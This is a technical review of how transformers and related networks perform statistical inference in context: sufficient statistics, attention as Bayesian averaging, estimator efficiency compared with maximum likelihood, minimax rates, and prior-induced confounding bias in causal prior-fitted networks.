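*Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (Chaudhry and Gadkari, 2026) looks for lost information by comparing two-layer transformers with a known best rule. Each problem has two equally common classes of points in 16 dimensions. The context contains 32 labelled points, and the network outputs the probability that a new point x belongs to class 1.

When the class distributions are known, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best rule compares the likelihood ratio, p(x | class 1) / p(x | class 0), with a threshold. The logarithm of this ratio is a minimal sufficient statistic for the class of x. When the classes are equally common, it is also the correct log-odds of class 1 given x, so a network can lower its training loss by outputting it.

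**Different means.** The classes are normal with variance 1 in every direction and centres k + μ and k − μ. Here μ is a random direction of length 1, and k is a random shift with a standard deviation of 3 per coordinate. The log-likelihood ratio is

−½‖x − k − μ‖² + ½‖x − k + μ‖² = 2μ·(x − k)

The network therefore has to infer both the direction and the shift from the context.

**Different variances.** Both classes are centred at zero, and their standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁ lie between 0.5 and 3. The log-likelihood ratio is

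8 log(σ₀²/σ₁²) + ½‖x‖²(1/σ₀² − 1/σ₁²)

which depends on x only through its squared length.

| Task | Network accuracy | Oracle accuracy | Linear correlation with the log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different means | 78.3% | 84.6% | 0.86 |
| Different variances | 83.0% | 84.0% | 0.60 |

The oracle uses the true values of μ, k, σ₀ and σ₁, so its accuracy is an upper bound that we should not expect any method working from 32 examples to reach. Most of the larger gap on the first task comes from estimation error, though Chaudhry and Gadkari interpret the gap as a sign that the network only approximates the best rule. With 16 examples per class, the estimate of μ has an error variance of 1/32 in each of the 16 coordinates, or ½ in total, while μ has squared length 1. The estimated direction then captures about 1/√1.5, or 82%, of the separation between the classes. Together with a small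 loss from estimating k, this lowers accuracy from 84% to about 79%, close to the network's 78.3%.

Estimation adds much less error on the variance task, because each variance is estimated from 256 numbers (16 examples with 16 coordinates each). The two results therefore don't show that the network handles variances better than means.

The correlation on the variance task was 0.60, but the rank correlation was 0.98, so the network ordered the points almost perfectly even though its log-odds were wrong. With σ₀ = 0.5 and σ₁ = 3, a typical point from class 1 has log-odds of about 250, and a network that output 10 instead would increase its log loss by less than 0.0001. Training therefore does very little to correct such errors. The network kept nearly all the relevant information, but its probabilities were inaccurate, mostly where the error has little practical effect.

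The network failed most clearly when the researchers tripled the standard deviation of the shift k to 9. Accuracy fell to 64.7% and the correlation to 0.57. Shifting every point by the same amount would not affect a procedure that estimated the two class centres and measured distances from their midpoint. The network's summary is therefore close to sufficient only near the range of shifts used in training.

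### Ablations and circuits

Chaudhry and Gadkari changed the network or its data in the first task and trained it again:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No position signals | 78.2% |
| Labels shuffled among the context points | 49.6% |
| Query and key matrices frozen at random values | 49.6% |
| Points and labels entered as separate tokens | 49.4% |
| 10% of context labels flipped in training | 70.2% |
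| 20% of context labels flipped in training | 53.3% |

The network evidently does not need the order of the examples, but it does need the correct pairing of points and labels. The researchers also conclude that it must learn its own measure of similarity, since accuracy fell to chance when they froze the query and key matrices. However, accuracy also fell to chance when they entered points and labels as separate tokens, which removes no information, so these results may mean that training failed, not that the network lacked something it needed. Flipped labels also reduced accuracy more than they had to, since a rule based on class averages would still reach roughly 77% with 10% of labels flipped and 74% with 20%.

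To trace the computation, the researchers applied the network's output layer to its intermediate activations. On the first task, these early readings already correlated with the log-likelihood ratio. On the variance task, the correlation was near zero until the final output. They also measured how closely each attention head's output aligns with the direction that determines the decision. Some first-layer heads had an alignment above 0.7 on the first task, while all were below 0.26 on the variance task.

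Chaudhry and Gadkari suggest that heads vote directly on the class when the best rule is linear, and that otherwise the first layer computes intermediate quantities such as squared lengths. They call this evidence correlational because they did not intervene on the heads. They also rule out a simpler explanation, a similarity-weighted average of the labels, which had a correlation of only about 0.33 with the network's output. But they tested only one measure of similarity, which did not correct for the shift.

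### When attention gives a sufficient summary

Feder and Urbanke divide Bayesian prediction into two steps, computing a sufficient statistic S and applying a function F that turns S into a forecast. They propose that attention selects and adds up the relevant observations, while the layers between attention steps learn F.

The right statistic depends on the training tasks, and so did the information the networks used. In one family of Markov chains with 64 symbols, every row of the transition table is a modified version of one common distribution, so when a symbol first appears, transitions from other symbols help to predict what follows it. In one such setting, a predictor that used only symbol counts did 0.211 bits worse than the exact Bayesian predictor, while the transformer did 0.012 bits worse. In a family without a common distribution, earlier transitions don't help to predict what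 follows a new symbol, and the transformer correctly gave all successors nearly equal probability.

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, sets out when a single attention step is Bayesian, mainly by organizing known results. Suppose the query vector q is a copy of one of the key vectors plus normal noise of variance √d in each of its d coordinates, and the prior probability of a key k is proportional to exp(‖k‖²/2√d). The log prior plus the log likelihood then equals the usual attention score, q·k/√d, plus a constant. The softmax weights are therefore the posterior probabilities that each key is the source of q, and the output is a posterior mean of the values. Unless all keys have the same length, the prior is artificial, since it gives longer keys just enough extra probability to cancel the ‖k‖² term in the log likelihood.

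A posterior mean can omit information needed for prediction. A posterior with equal weight on −1 and 1 has the same mean as one with all its weight on 0, so a later layer that receives only the mean cannot recover the average square.

The mean is enough when the values are themselves predictions. In the urn version of the coin example, after 7 heads in ten tosses, the next toss copies each earlier toss with probability 1/12 and is a fresh draw from the prior with probability 2/12. An attention layer could reproduce this by giving each toss a weight of 1/12 and a start token a weight of 2/12. With values of 1 for heads, 0 for tails and ½ for the start token, its output is

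(7 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × ½) / 12 = 0.667

This is exactly the Bayesian prediction. Without the start token, equal weights would give 0.7 both for 7 heads in 10 tosses and for 70 in 100, although the correct predictions are 0.667 and 0.696.

For a whole network, Chedid uses a decomposition of the average log loss above that of the best predictor:

excess loss = information lost by the summary + error of the prediction head

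The prediction head turns the network's summary of the context into probabilities. Suppose two equally likely contexts imply probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for an event, but the network maps both to the same summary. The best prediction from that summary is 0.5, which has an expected log loss 0.368 nats higher than predicting the correct probability for each context. If the head outputs 0.6 instead, the loss rises by another 0.020 nats, and further training of the head can remove only this second increase.

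### Models with no fixed-size sufficient statistic

Coin flips and normal data are unusually easy to summarize. A classical theorem shows that only exponential families, such as the normal, Bernoulli and Poisson distributions, have a sufficient statistic that stays the same size as data accumulate. The theorem assumes smoothness conditions and a range of possible outcomes that does not depend on the parameter. For Cauchy data or a typical mixture of normal distributions, an exact summary must grow with the dataset.

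One attention layer that averages a fixed set of features over the rows cannot be sufficient for such models at every sample size. A deeper network is less limited because its later layers can use the individual rows again. For example, the maximum-likelihood centre m of Cauchy data is a weighted mean with weights 1/(1 + (yᵢ − m)²), which depend on m itself. For the data (0, 3, 3), we can start from the ordinary mean of 2 and update the weights repeatedly, which gives 2.5, 2.76 and 2.83, close to the final 2.84. Successive layers could each perform one update, although this does not show that trained networks do so.

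Zhang and colleagues included an example for which sufficient statistics might seem hard to identify. Their transformers received points drawn uniformly from one of 784 rectangles, and a probe tried to recover the posterior over all of them. With 50 points, it identified the correct rectangle 99.5% of the time when the grid was evenly spaced and 88.5% when it was not. But this example has a small sufficient statistic after all, since the smallest and largest values of each coordinate determine the posterior for a given number of points. (The theorem does not apply because the range of the data depends on the rectangle.)

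Summary networks provide a more practical test. Many scientific simulators produce data from parameters but have no usable likelihood, so researchers compress the output before estimating the parameters. Pickens, Gohel and Satya (2026), in *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation*, used TabPFN version 2 for this compression without changing its weights:

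1. For each parameter, give TabPFN up to 1,000 simulated runs as context, with the simulator's output as features and the parameter as the outcome.
2. Enter another run as the query and record the activations in the last layer.
3. Join the activations for all parameters and compress them to 64 numbers.
4. Train a separate network on 10,000 simulations to turn these numbers into a posterior.

The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish samples from this posterior and from a reference posterior. An accuracy of 50% would mean the classifier could not tell them apart. Of the 17 problems, the TabPFN summary gave the best result on four, including a Gaussian mixture, and a summary trained for the specific problem was best on two. Sampling parameters directly from TabPFN's predictions was best on the other eleven.

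Probes often recovered the mean and quantiles of individual parameters from the TabPFN summary. The dependence between parameters was harder to reproduce. On every problem, the classifier detected errors more easily in the joint posterior than in single parameters, by 2.5 to 22.6 percentage points. This fits TabPFN's training, in which it predicts one outcome at a time.

Results on two of the time-series problems suggest that the lack of a small sufficient statistic was not the main difficulty. For the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which a value fluctuates around a long-run mean, five sums computed from the 100 observations are sufficient, and they fit easily in a 64-number summary. The other problem, a toy model of solar activity, has no obvious short summary. Yet the gap between joint and single-parameter errors was almost the same in both, at 14.4 and 14.8 points. Pickens and colleagues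 could not fully separate the information lost in the summary from the errors of the network that produced the posterior, so the cause of the gap remains uncertain.

### What a sufficient summary makes possible

A network would be much easier to audit if its output depended only on a small sufficient summary of the data. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 100 coin tosses, but a network that uses only the number of heads has just 101 possible outputs. A tester could record the interval for every count and use the binomial distribution to calculate the procedure's exact coverage at any fixed θ, without knowing the network's weights.

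Users can also enforce sufficiency by averaging a network's estimates over all datasets with the same sufficient statistic. By the Rao–Blackwell theorem, this averaging never increases an estimator's expected squared error at any parameter value, so the guarantee holds for every task within the assumed model. For example, the first of ten coin tosses is an estimate of θ with variance θ(1 − θ). Averaging it over all orders of the ten tosses gives the share of heads, which has one tenth of that variance. The averaging does not remove bias, and it may destroy useful information if the assumed model is wrong. In the Cauchy example, averaging over datasets with the same mean and variance would erase the difference between (0, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 4).

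Sufficiency does not make the reported probabilities correct. A network that reported the square of the right probability, for example 0.44 instead of 0.67, would retain all the information and pass every invariance test. A user with labelled data could correct this error by recalibrating the outputs, but recalibration cannot restore information that the network has discarded.

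## Efficiency: how much the network extracts from each observation

Efficiency measures how close an estimator's error comes to the smallest error possible with the same amount of data. A network can keep all the information in the data and still be inefficient if it uses that information poorly.

### Fisher information and the Cramér–Rao bound

The score of an observation y is the derivative of log p(y | θ) with respect to θ. It shows how strongly the observation favours a slightly larger θ. At the true θ the score averages zero, and its variance is the Fisher information I(θ). For a normal observation with unknown mean μ and known standard deviation σ, the score is (y − μ)/σ² and the information is 1/σ², so less noisy observations carry more information.

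The Cramér–Rao bound states that an unbiased estimator T based on n independent observations has a variance of at least 1/(nI(θ)). To derive it, let S be the sum of the n scores, which has mean zero and variance nI(θ). Because T is unbiased, E(T) = θ for every θ, and differentiating both sides gives E(TS) = 1. The covariance of T and S is therefore 1. A squared covariance never exceeds the product of the two variances, so

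1 ≤ Var(T) × nI(θ)

For normal data the bound is σ²/n, and the sample mean attains it. The sample median is also unbiased, but its variance in large samples is about πσ²/(2n). The median's relative efficiency, defined as the mean's variance divided by the median's, is therefore 2/π, or about 0.64. An analyst needs about 157 observations to estimate the center as precisely with the median as with the mean of 100 observations, although the median is less sensitive to outliers.

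An estimator is asymptotically efficient if its error, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/I(θ). The maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable, has this property in smooth models with a fixed number of parameters. Efficiency also gives a confidence interval, because the standard error is about 1/√(nI(θ)), which the user can evaluate at the estimate. A proof that a trained network is efficient at every fixed θ would therefore guarantee the interval's coverage in large samples, which a predictive distribution alone cannot do.

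### How a Bayes rule can beat maximum likelihood

The bound above applies only to unbiased estimators. If an estimator has bias b(θ), the lower limit on its variance becomes (1 + b′(θ))²/(nI(θ)), which is smaller when the estimator pulls its estimates towards a centre. The squared bias adds to the squared error, but near the centre the reduction in variance is larger, as with the posterior mean of ten normal observations described earlier. With n observations in that example, the prior has the same effect as one extra observation, so the average squared error is 1/(n + 1) instead of 1/n. This is 9% lower at n = 10 and 1% lower at n = 100. In large samples, no estimator can improve on the efficient limit except at a negligible set of parameter values.

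A network that closely approximates the posterior mean should therefore beat maximum likelihood in small samples on tasks like those in training, and match it in large samples. Matching it is harder because the error of maximum likelihood keeps shrinking as data accumulate, so a flaw in the network that hardly matters with 100 observations can cause most of the network's error with 10,000.

### Li and Yang's losses and architecture

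Li and Yang train networks to output estimates and selections instead of predictions. The training loss determines the ideal output, and each ideal output approaches a classical counterpart in large samples.

| Problem | Training loss | Ideal output | Classical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating parameters | Squared error | Posterior mean | Maximum likelihood |
| Choosing a model | Log loss | Posterior probability of each model | BIC |
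| Finding relevant variables | Squared error plus log loss for each variable | Posterior mean, and the probability that each variable matters | Extended BIC |

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts ½ log n per parameter from a model's maximized log-likelihood. The extended version adds a penalty for the number of possible sets of variables. The network trains on the parameters and models that generated the simulated data, not on these classical answers.

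The architecture, Residual Recurrent Deep Sets (RRDS), works as follows:

1. A small network converts each observation into a list of numbers, and RRDS averages these lists over the dataset.
2. Another small network turns the average into an initial state z, such as a rough estimate.
3. A network φ reads every observation again, together with z, and RRDS averages the results.
4. A network ρ turns that average into a correction, which RRDS adds to z.
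5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat with the same φ and ρ.

Each refinement therefore computes

new z = z + ρ((1/n) Σ φ(xᵢ, z), z)

The averages make the order of the observations irrelevant, and the number of weights depends on neither the sample size nor the number of refinements. Rereading the observations matters because most statistical models have no sufficient statistic of fixed size. RRDS has no attention layers, so its theorems do not apply to TabPFN or language models.

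### From the posterior mean to maximum likelihood

The proof relies on a classical shortcut, the one-step estimator. It starts from a rough estimate and makes one correction:

new estimate = old estimate + (average score at the old estimate) / (Fisher information there)

For example, let y = βx + e, where x is standard normal and e has standard deviation σ. The product xy has expectation β, so the average b₀ of the products xᵢyᵢ is an unbiased estimate of the slope. It is inefficient, with a variance of (2β² + σ²)/n, compared with about σ²/n for least squares. The score here is x(y − βx)/σ² and the information is 1/σ², so the correction gives

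b₁ = b₀ + (1/n) Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − b₀xᵢ)

Substituting yᵢ = βxᵢ + eᵢ shows what happens to the error:

b₁ − β = (b₀ − β)(1 − (1/n) Σ xᵢ²) + (1/n) Σ xᵢeᵢ

Both factors of the product shrink like 1/√n, so the product shrinks like 1/n and soon becomes negligible. The remaining average has variance σ²/n, the efficient value. With β = σ = 1 and 100 observations, the mean squared error is 0.030 for b₀, 0.0111 for b₁ and 0.0102 for least squares.

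The rough estimate and the correction both use averages over the observations, so an RRDS network with one refinement can do the whole calculation. Its components only have to approximate functions of one observation and the current estimate, so it avoids the exponential growth in size mentioned earlier.

Training leads to the posterior mean, not to the one-step estimator, so Li and Yang must connect the two. They prove that the mean squared difference between the posterior mean and the maximum likelihood estimate, averaged over the task distribution, is of order 1/n², which is negligible next to the estimation error of order 1/n. The constructed network is close to the maximum likelihood estimate and therefore also to the posterior mean. The excess training loss equals the mean squared distance from the posterior mean, so any network with nearly minimal loss must be close to the maximum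 likelihood estimate too.

### The efficiency theorems and their conditions

For a fixed task, Li and Yang construct a network's weights by hand. Let κ = (d + p)/r, where d is the number of values per observation, p is the number of parameters, and r measures the smoothness of the likelihood. For any accuracy ε, a network with about ε^(−κ) weights produces an estimate from n observations whose mean squared distance from the maximum likelihood estimate is of order ε² + 1/n². If ε shrinks faster than 1/√n, the network is asymptotically efficient at every fixed parameter value inside a chosen region. The theorem assumes a correct and smooth model, bounded observations, and a fixed number of parameters that some set of averages can identify. An extension covers unbounded observations.

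For a trained network, the mean squared distance from maximum likelihood on a new random task is at most a constant times

W(log² n + log M)/M + ε² + (1 + J)/n² + optimization error

where W is the number of weights and M the number of training tasks. The constant J measures how abruptly the density of the training prior changes, and it must be finite, which rules out a uniform prior. The trained network is efficient if the terms for finite training data, approximation and optimization all shrink faster than 1/n. It is then enough for W to grow like n^(κ/2) and M like n^(κ/2 + 1), apart from logarithmic factors. With one value per observation, two parameters and r = 3, κ is 1, so datasets 100 times as large require about 10 times the weights and 1,000 times the training tasks.

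If the likelihood is analytic, a stronger form of smoothness, W needs to grow only like a power of log n, and M almost in proportion to n. The logarithmic factors are still large, however. For the same number of values and parameters, n(log n)⁸ tasks are sufficient, which is about 5 billion at n = 1,000, whereas the experiments used 50,000 to 200,000. The theorem therefore shows how the requirements grow with n but is not a practical guide to how much training is enough.

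The guarantees for fixed tasks and for trained networks do not overlap:

| Problem | Constructed network, one fixed task | Trained network, random new task |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating parameters | Efficient at each fixed parameter value | Efficient with probability approaching 1 |
| Choosing a model | Chance of a wrong choice approaches 0 if each competitor is either clearly wrong or a larger model that contains the truth | Average chance of a wrong choice approaches 0 if nearly indistinguishable models are rare |
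| Finding relevant variables | Bounds on estimation and prediction error at each fixed set of coefficients | Bounds on average estimation error and the average number of misclassified variables |

A user analysing one dataset would need the fixed-task guarantee for a trained network, which Li and Yang's theory does not provide.

Li and Yang's result is still stronger than earlier theory. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (Rödder, Hentschel and Engelke, 2025) splits the average risk of a neural estimator into several terms and gives conditions under which each vanishes. According to Li and Yang, that analysis can require the number of training tasks to grow faster than exponentially with the sample size. It also assesses efficiency by comparing average risk with that of the Bayes rule, which does not establish the normal distribution that standard errors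 rely on.

### Experiments against classical methods

Li and Yang compared RRDS with maximum likelihood on linear and logistic regressions with five coefficients, each drawn uniformly between −2 and 2. The theorem for trained networks does not cover this set-up, because the prior is uniform and the inputs are normal. They trained a separate network, with 100,000 weights and 12 refinements, for each model and sample size. The table gives the mean squared error of the coefficient estimates over 5,000 new tasks. They set the ridge penalty using simulated tasks, so ridge regression also used information from the prior.

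| Model | Observations | Maximum likelihood | RRDS | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 250 | 0.135 | 0.134 | 0.132 |
| Linear | 1,000 | 0.0337 | 0.0360 | 0.0336 |
| Logistic | 250 | 0.284 | 0.192 | 0.211 |
| Logistic | 1,000 | 0.0592 | 0.0543 | 0.0553 |

The network's largest gain over maximum likelihood was in logistic regression with 250 observations, where its error was 32% lower. Ridge regression achieved almost four-fifths of this gain, so most of it seems to come from knowing the task distribution. In linear regression with 1,000 observations, the network's error was 7% higher than maximum likelihood's.

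Longer training narrowed the gap at large sample sizes. For logistic regression with 8,000 observations, quadrupling the number of tasks to 200,000 and training for more steps reduced the mean squared distance between the network and maximum likelihood from 36% to 14% of maximum likelihood's error. The network's error was then only 2% above that of maximum likelihood. Without the additional steps, the extra tasks reduced the distance only to 34%. More refinements also helped, although one is enough in the theory. In the same setting, the distance was 212% after one refinement and 54% after three.

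An efficient estimator should also give good bootstrap intervals, and these take little compute because the network needs only one pass per resampled dataset. In linear regression, coverage approached 95% and stayed close to maximum likelihood's. In logistic regression, coverage was lower. The bootstrap standard deviations were about 4% to 7% smaller than the actual spread of the errors, and using the actual spread instead brought average coverage to between 94.6% and 94.9%.

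The comparison with BIC used two models that mix logistic and linear regression, one with the mixing probability fixed at ½ and the other with it free. With 1,000 observations, RRDS and BIC were about equally accurate. With 35, RRDS was more accurate when the true probability was moderately far from ½. The possible gain is small, because the exact Bayes rule and BIC disagree only when 12 or 23 of the 35 observations come from the logistic part. By the binomial distribution, the Bayes rule's advantage is at most about 5 percentage points.

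For variable selection, Li and Yang simulated regressions with 1,000 observations and ten variables, three of which were relevant. Once the effects were moderately strong, RRDS identified the relevant variables more accurately than the lasso and a related penalized method. It also estimated the coefficients more accurately over most of the range. But the training tasks always had exactly three relevant variables, information that was not available to the penalized methods.

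A test on astronomical data has a similar limitation. The task was to fit a logistic regression that identifies pulsars, with the fit to all 15,398 evaluation records as the reference. In samples of 500, maximum likelihood had a mean squared error of 172.6 in the direction in which the data were least informative, compared with 7.9 for RRDS. However, Li and Yang had used another 2,500 records to choose the range of coefficients for the training prior, so the result is more evidence of the value of a good prior than of better use of the 500 observations.

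### Losing efficiency in long contexts

RRDS networks became less efficient as datasets grew while the network stayed the same size. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, found a similar pattern in transformers. Their tasks were curves made of sines and cosines, with up to ten frequencies and random weights. They trained 12-layer transformers on prompts of 50 noisy examples and tested them on prompts of up to 100. They compared the transformers with Bayesian model averaging, which fits a ridge regression for each possible number of frequencies and averages the predictions, weighted by posterior probability. No other method has a lower average error on these tasks.

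Joo and Klabjan's performance ratio is the number of examples a method needs to reach a given error, divided by the number the best method in the comparison needs. A ratio of 1.57 would correspond to the median's relative efficiency of 0.64. They ranked all the transformer's errors from largest to smallest and used quantiles of this ranking as targets, so a higher quantile is a stricter target. They averaged the ratio over nine combinations of signal and noise.

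| Target quantile | Performance ratio | Equivalent efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (about 19 examples) | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 1.45 | 0.69 |

With few examples, the transformer also beat methods that select one number of frequencies by BIC or similar criteria. At quantiles of 0.8 and above, it failed to reach the target in about a fifth of the settings, even with three times as many examples as the best method in the comparison. Its error kept falling as the context grew, but its predictions stopped getting closer to those of Bayesian model averaging, while the predictions from BIC continued to get closer.

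Joo and Klabjan attribute the loss to excess risk, their term for the amortization error defined earlier. Suppose the optimal predictor's reducible error after t examples is C/t, and the transformer adds a constant excess ε. To reach a target q, the optimal predictor needs C/q examples and the transformer C/(q − ε), so

performance ratio = q / (q − ε)

The ratio is 1.11 when the target is ten times the excess ε and 2 when it is twice the excess. It goes to infinity as the target approaches ε. A small, constant excess therefore has little effect on efficiency with short prompts but greatly reduces it with long ones.

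Joo and Klabjan's evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the loss of efficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning. Their theorem derives the loss from an assumption that the excess risk stays above some positive constant in long contexts. In one setting they trained on prompts of up to 200 examples and tried models up to three times the size, and the excess risk fell but did not vanish. The strictest targets also usually required more than 50 examples, beyond the length used in training. At 50 examples the average quantile was 0.6, and at that quantile the ratio was still between 1.1 and 1.2.

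No direct reply appears to have been published, but Li and Yang's theory limits how far Joo and Klabjan's conclusion applies. It shows that some networks that infer from a dataset without changing their weights remain efficient, provided that network size and training grow with the sample size. Joo and Klabjan instead analyze one trained network as it receives ever longer prompts, which is the situation of someone using a downloaded model.

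Li and Yang offer a partial remedy for long datasets. The user divides the data into blocks of the training size n₀, runs the network on each block and averages the estimates. Averaging reduces the random error but not the bias, which is of order 1/n₀ in each block's estimate. The average is therefore efficient only if the full sample size is much smaller than n₀². With blocks of 500 observations, the bias and the standard error are of the same order at 250,000 observations.

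### Minimax rates for unknown curves

When the regression function can have any smooth shape, there is no fixed list of parameters and no Fisher information bound of the usual kind. Statisticians use the minimax rate instead, which describes how fast the smallest achievable worst-case error shrinks. For functions of d inputs with smoothness α (roughly the number of derivatives), the rate for the mean squared error is

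n^(−2α/(2α + d))

With α = 2, halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data for one input and 11 times as much for ten.

In 2024, Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki proved that transformers can nearly attain such rates in context by representing the function as a sum of wavelets. Shen and colleagues later obtained the rate for α ≤ 1 with transformers that imitate a local average. Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, obtained it for every α > 0. The number of weights in their transformers grows like log n, compared with n^(d/(2α + d)) for Kim and coauthors and n for Shen and colleagues.

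Ching and colleagues' transformer weights each example by its closeness to the query, forms polynomial terms, and takes about log n gradient steps towards the weighted least-squares fit. It needs on the order of n^(2α/(2α + d)) log³ n training prompts. The proof uses linear attention with ordinary feed-forward layers, and they state that it carries over to softmax attention with minor changes. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) studies classification and measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each log ratio capped at a constant.

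The minimax result for regression is weaker than it sounds for three reasons. The theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss over the training prompts. The error is averaged over functions from the training prior, so it does not bound the error for the worst function. A rate also ignores constant factors. For example, the median attains the same 1/n rate as the mean but wastes more than a third of the data.

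The theorem also assumes a separate network is trained for each context length. A network trained for one length may continue to use too wide a neighbourhood on longer prompts, like the window smoother described earlier.

### Exact errors for linear attention

For linear attention, theorists can calculate the error itself, including constants. Consider d independent standard normal inputs, noise with variance 1, and coefficients whose squares add up to 1 on average. A single layer with the best possible scale factor multiplies the average of the products xᵢyᵢ by n/(n + A), where A = 2d + 1. The mean squared error of its coefficients is

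A / (n + A)

With 20 inputs, this gives 0.170 at 200 examples and 0.0201 at 2,000, compared with 0.112 and 0.0101 for least squares. The layer's relative efficiency falls from 0.66 to 0.50, and its limit is 20/41, or 0.49. It is inefficient because a single layer computes only a rescaled version of b₀, the rough estimate from the one-step example. Two layers with a step size of 1 compute b₁, which is asymptotically efficient.

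This calculation assumes unlimited training. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) derives the exact error of a single linear attention layer trained on finitely many linear regression prompts. The result holds in a limit where the context length and the number of distinct training tasks grow in proportion to the input dimension, and the number of training prompts grows with the square of that dimension. The theory reproduces the change from memorizing tasks to general in-context learning as the training tasks become more diverse. It does not cover softmax attention or deep networks.

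*Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) studies deeper linear networks with a single adjustable parameter that acts as a step size. If this parameter is in a suitable range, the excess error consists of a bias that shrinks geometrically with depth and a noise term of order d/n, the same order as for least squares. The result assumes that the parameter is chosen in advance and does not show that training on finitely many prompts would find a suitable value.

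The single-layer formula also shows how a fixed network can lose efficiency in long contexts. The best scale factor for 200 examples and 20 inputs is 200/241, or 0.83. With 2,000 examples, the same layer has an error of 0.043, more than twice that of a layer trained for that length. However long the context, the error never falls below (1 − 0.83)², or about 0.029, because the layer still shrinks its estimates as if it had only 200 examples.

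## Treatment effects: when data do not overrule the prior

The effect of a medical treatment is a single number, but estimating it requires estimating functions of the patients' characteristics. The efficiency theory for models with a fixed set of parameters does not cover this case. A prior over those functions can bias the estimated effect even in large datasets.

### A procedure that seemed harmless

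Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, built a simulation from the records of 570 patients at two American hospitals. All had an endoscopic examination of the bile and pancreatic ducts, and doctors also cut a small muscle at the duct opening in 331 of them. The question is whether the cut causes pancreatitis. These counts follow from the probabilities that the study published:

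| Hospital | Pancreatitis with the cut | Pancreatitis without the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 22 of 116 (19.0%) |
| Indiana | 31 of 288 (10.8%) | 10 of 123 (8.1%) |
| Both | 45 of 331 (13.6%) | 32 of 239 (13.4%) |

Overall, the cut seems harmless, but within each hospital the patients who had it did worse. The overall comparison is misleading because doctors in Indiana made the cut more often and their patients had less pancreatitis anyway. This distortion is called confounding, and it occurs when a characteristic influences both the treatment and the outcome.

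The average treatment effect (ATE) is the average outcome if everyone received the treatment minus the average if nobody did. If the hospital were the only confounder, one could weight the two within-hospital differences by the number of patients, which gives an increase of 5.7 percentage points. Adjusting also for age, sex and one diagnosis gives 6.2 points. (The study's text puts a minus sign on this effect, but its probabilities imply an increase.)

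The outcome model μₐ(x) is the expected outcome for a patient with characteristics x under treatment a, where a is 1 or 0. The propensity score π(x) is the probability that such a patient receives the treatment, here 27% in Michigan and 70% in Indiana. A plug-in estimate averages μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) over the patients and does not use the propensity score.

### The Bernstein–von Mises property

In smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate. In the earlier normal example with a true mean of 3, the credible interval's coverage rises from 86% with 10 observations to 94.9% with 1,000. In general, the posterior in these models approaches a normal distribution centred on an efficient estimator (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem), so credible intervals come to match that estimator's confidence intervals.

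For a treatment effect ψ, the corresponding property is

√n(ψ − ψ̂), given the data, approaches N(0, V)

Here ψ̂ is an efficient estimator and V is the semiparametric efficiency bound, so V/n is the smallest large-sample variance possible when the outcome model and the propensity score can be almost any functions.

This property often fails for flexible Bayesian models, as Yiu, Fong and colleagues (2023) explain in *Semiparametric posterior corrections*. Such models must smooth the data to predict well, and the smoothing bias carries over to the effect estimate. For the property to hold, this bias must shrink faster than 1/√n. Suppose it shrinks like n^(−1/4) and equals one standard error at 1,000 rows. At 16,000 rows the bias is half as large but equals two standard errors, and coverage falls from 83% to 48%.

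### How a prior can favour unconfounded tasks

No developer has to assume that confounding is rare. The assumption can arise by accident when a prior covers many covariates, as Linero (2021) showed in *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior*. The argument is simplest for a treatment given in doses:

1. Let the dose be Σφⱼxⱼ plus noise, and the outcome Σβⱼxⱼ plus the treatment effect plus noise, with P independent covariates. All covariates and noise terms have variance 1.
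2. Draw every φⱼ and βⱼ independently from a standard normal distribution.
3. A comparison that ignores the covariates then has a bias per unit of dose of Σβⱼφⱼ / (1 + Σφⱼ²).
4. The products βⱼφⱼ are positive as often as negative, so their sum grows only like √P. The denominator grows like P.
5. The bias therefore has a standard deviation of about 1/√P, which is 0.1 with 100 covariates and 0.01 with 10,000.

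In other words, the prior treats strong confounding as nearly impossible, although each coefficient can take a wide range of values.

More data may not correct this, because the posterior splits into two separate factors:

p(β, φ | data) ∝ [p(β) × likelihood of the outcomes] × [p(φ) × likelihood of the doses]

The first factor does not contain φ, so evidence about how doctors chose the doses does not affect the outcome model, even if it shows that they relied heavily on one covariate. Linero also derives the bias of ridge regression when the number of covariates grows in proportion to the number of patients. If there are as many independent covariates as patients, the covariates explain half the variance of the dose, and the penalty is 1 in Linero's scaling, the formula implies that about three quarters of the confounding remains in the estimate, however large the dataset.

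Statisticians knew about this problem before PFNs existed. *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016) named it regularization-induced confounding. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) stresses that the bias can be extreme even if the data include every confounder and the model is correct.

Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* that PFNs inherit the problem, which they call prior-induced confounding bias. They examined TabPFN and two PFNs trained on causal tasks, CausalPFN and CausalFM. They drew 512 datasets of 10,000 rows from each model's prior and measured confounding as the ATE minus the raw difference in means, in standard deviations of the outcome. The values clustered around zero for all three priors, compared with about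 0.18 for the medical example.

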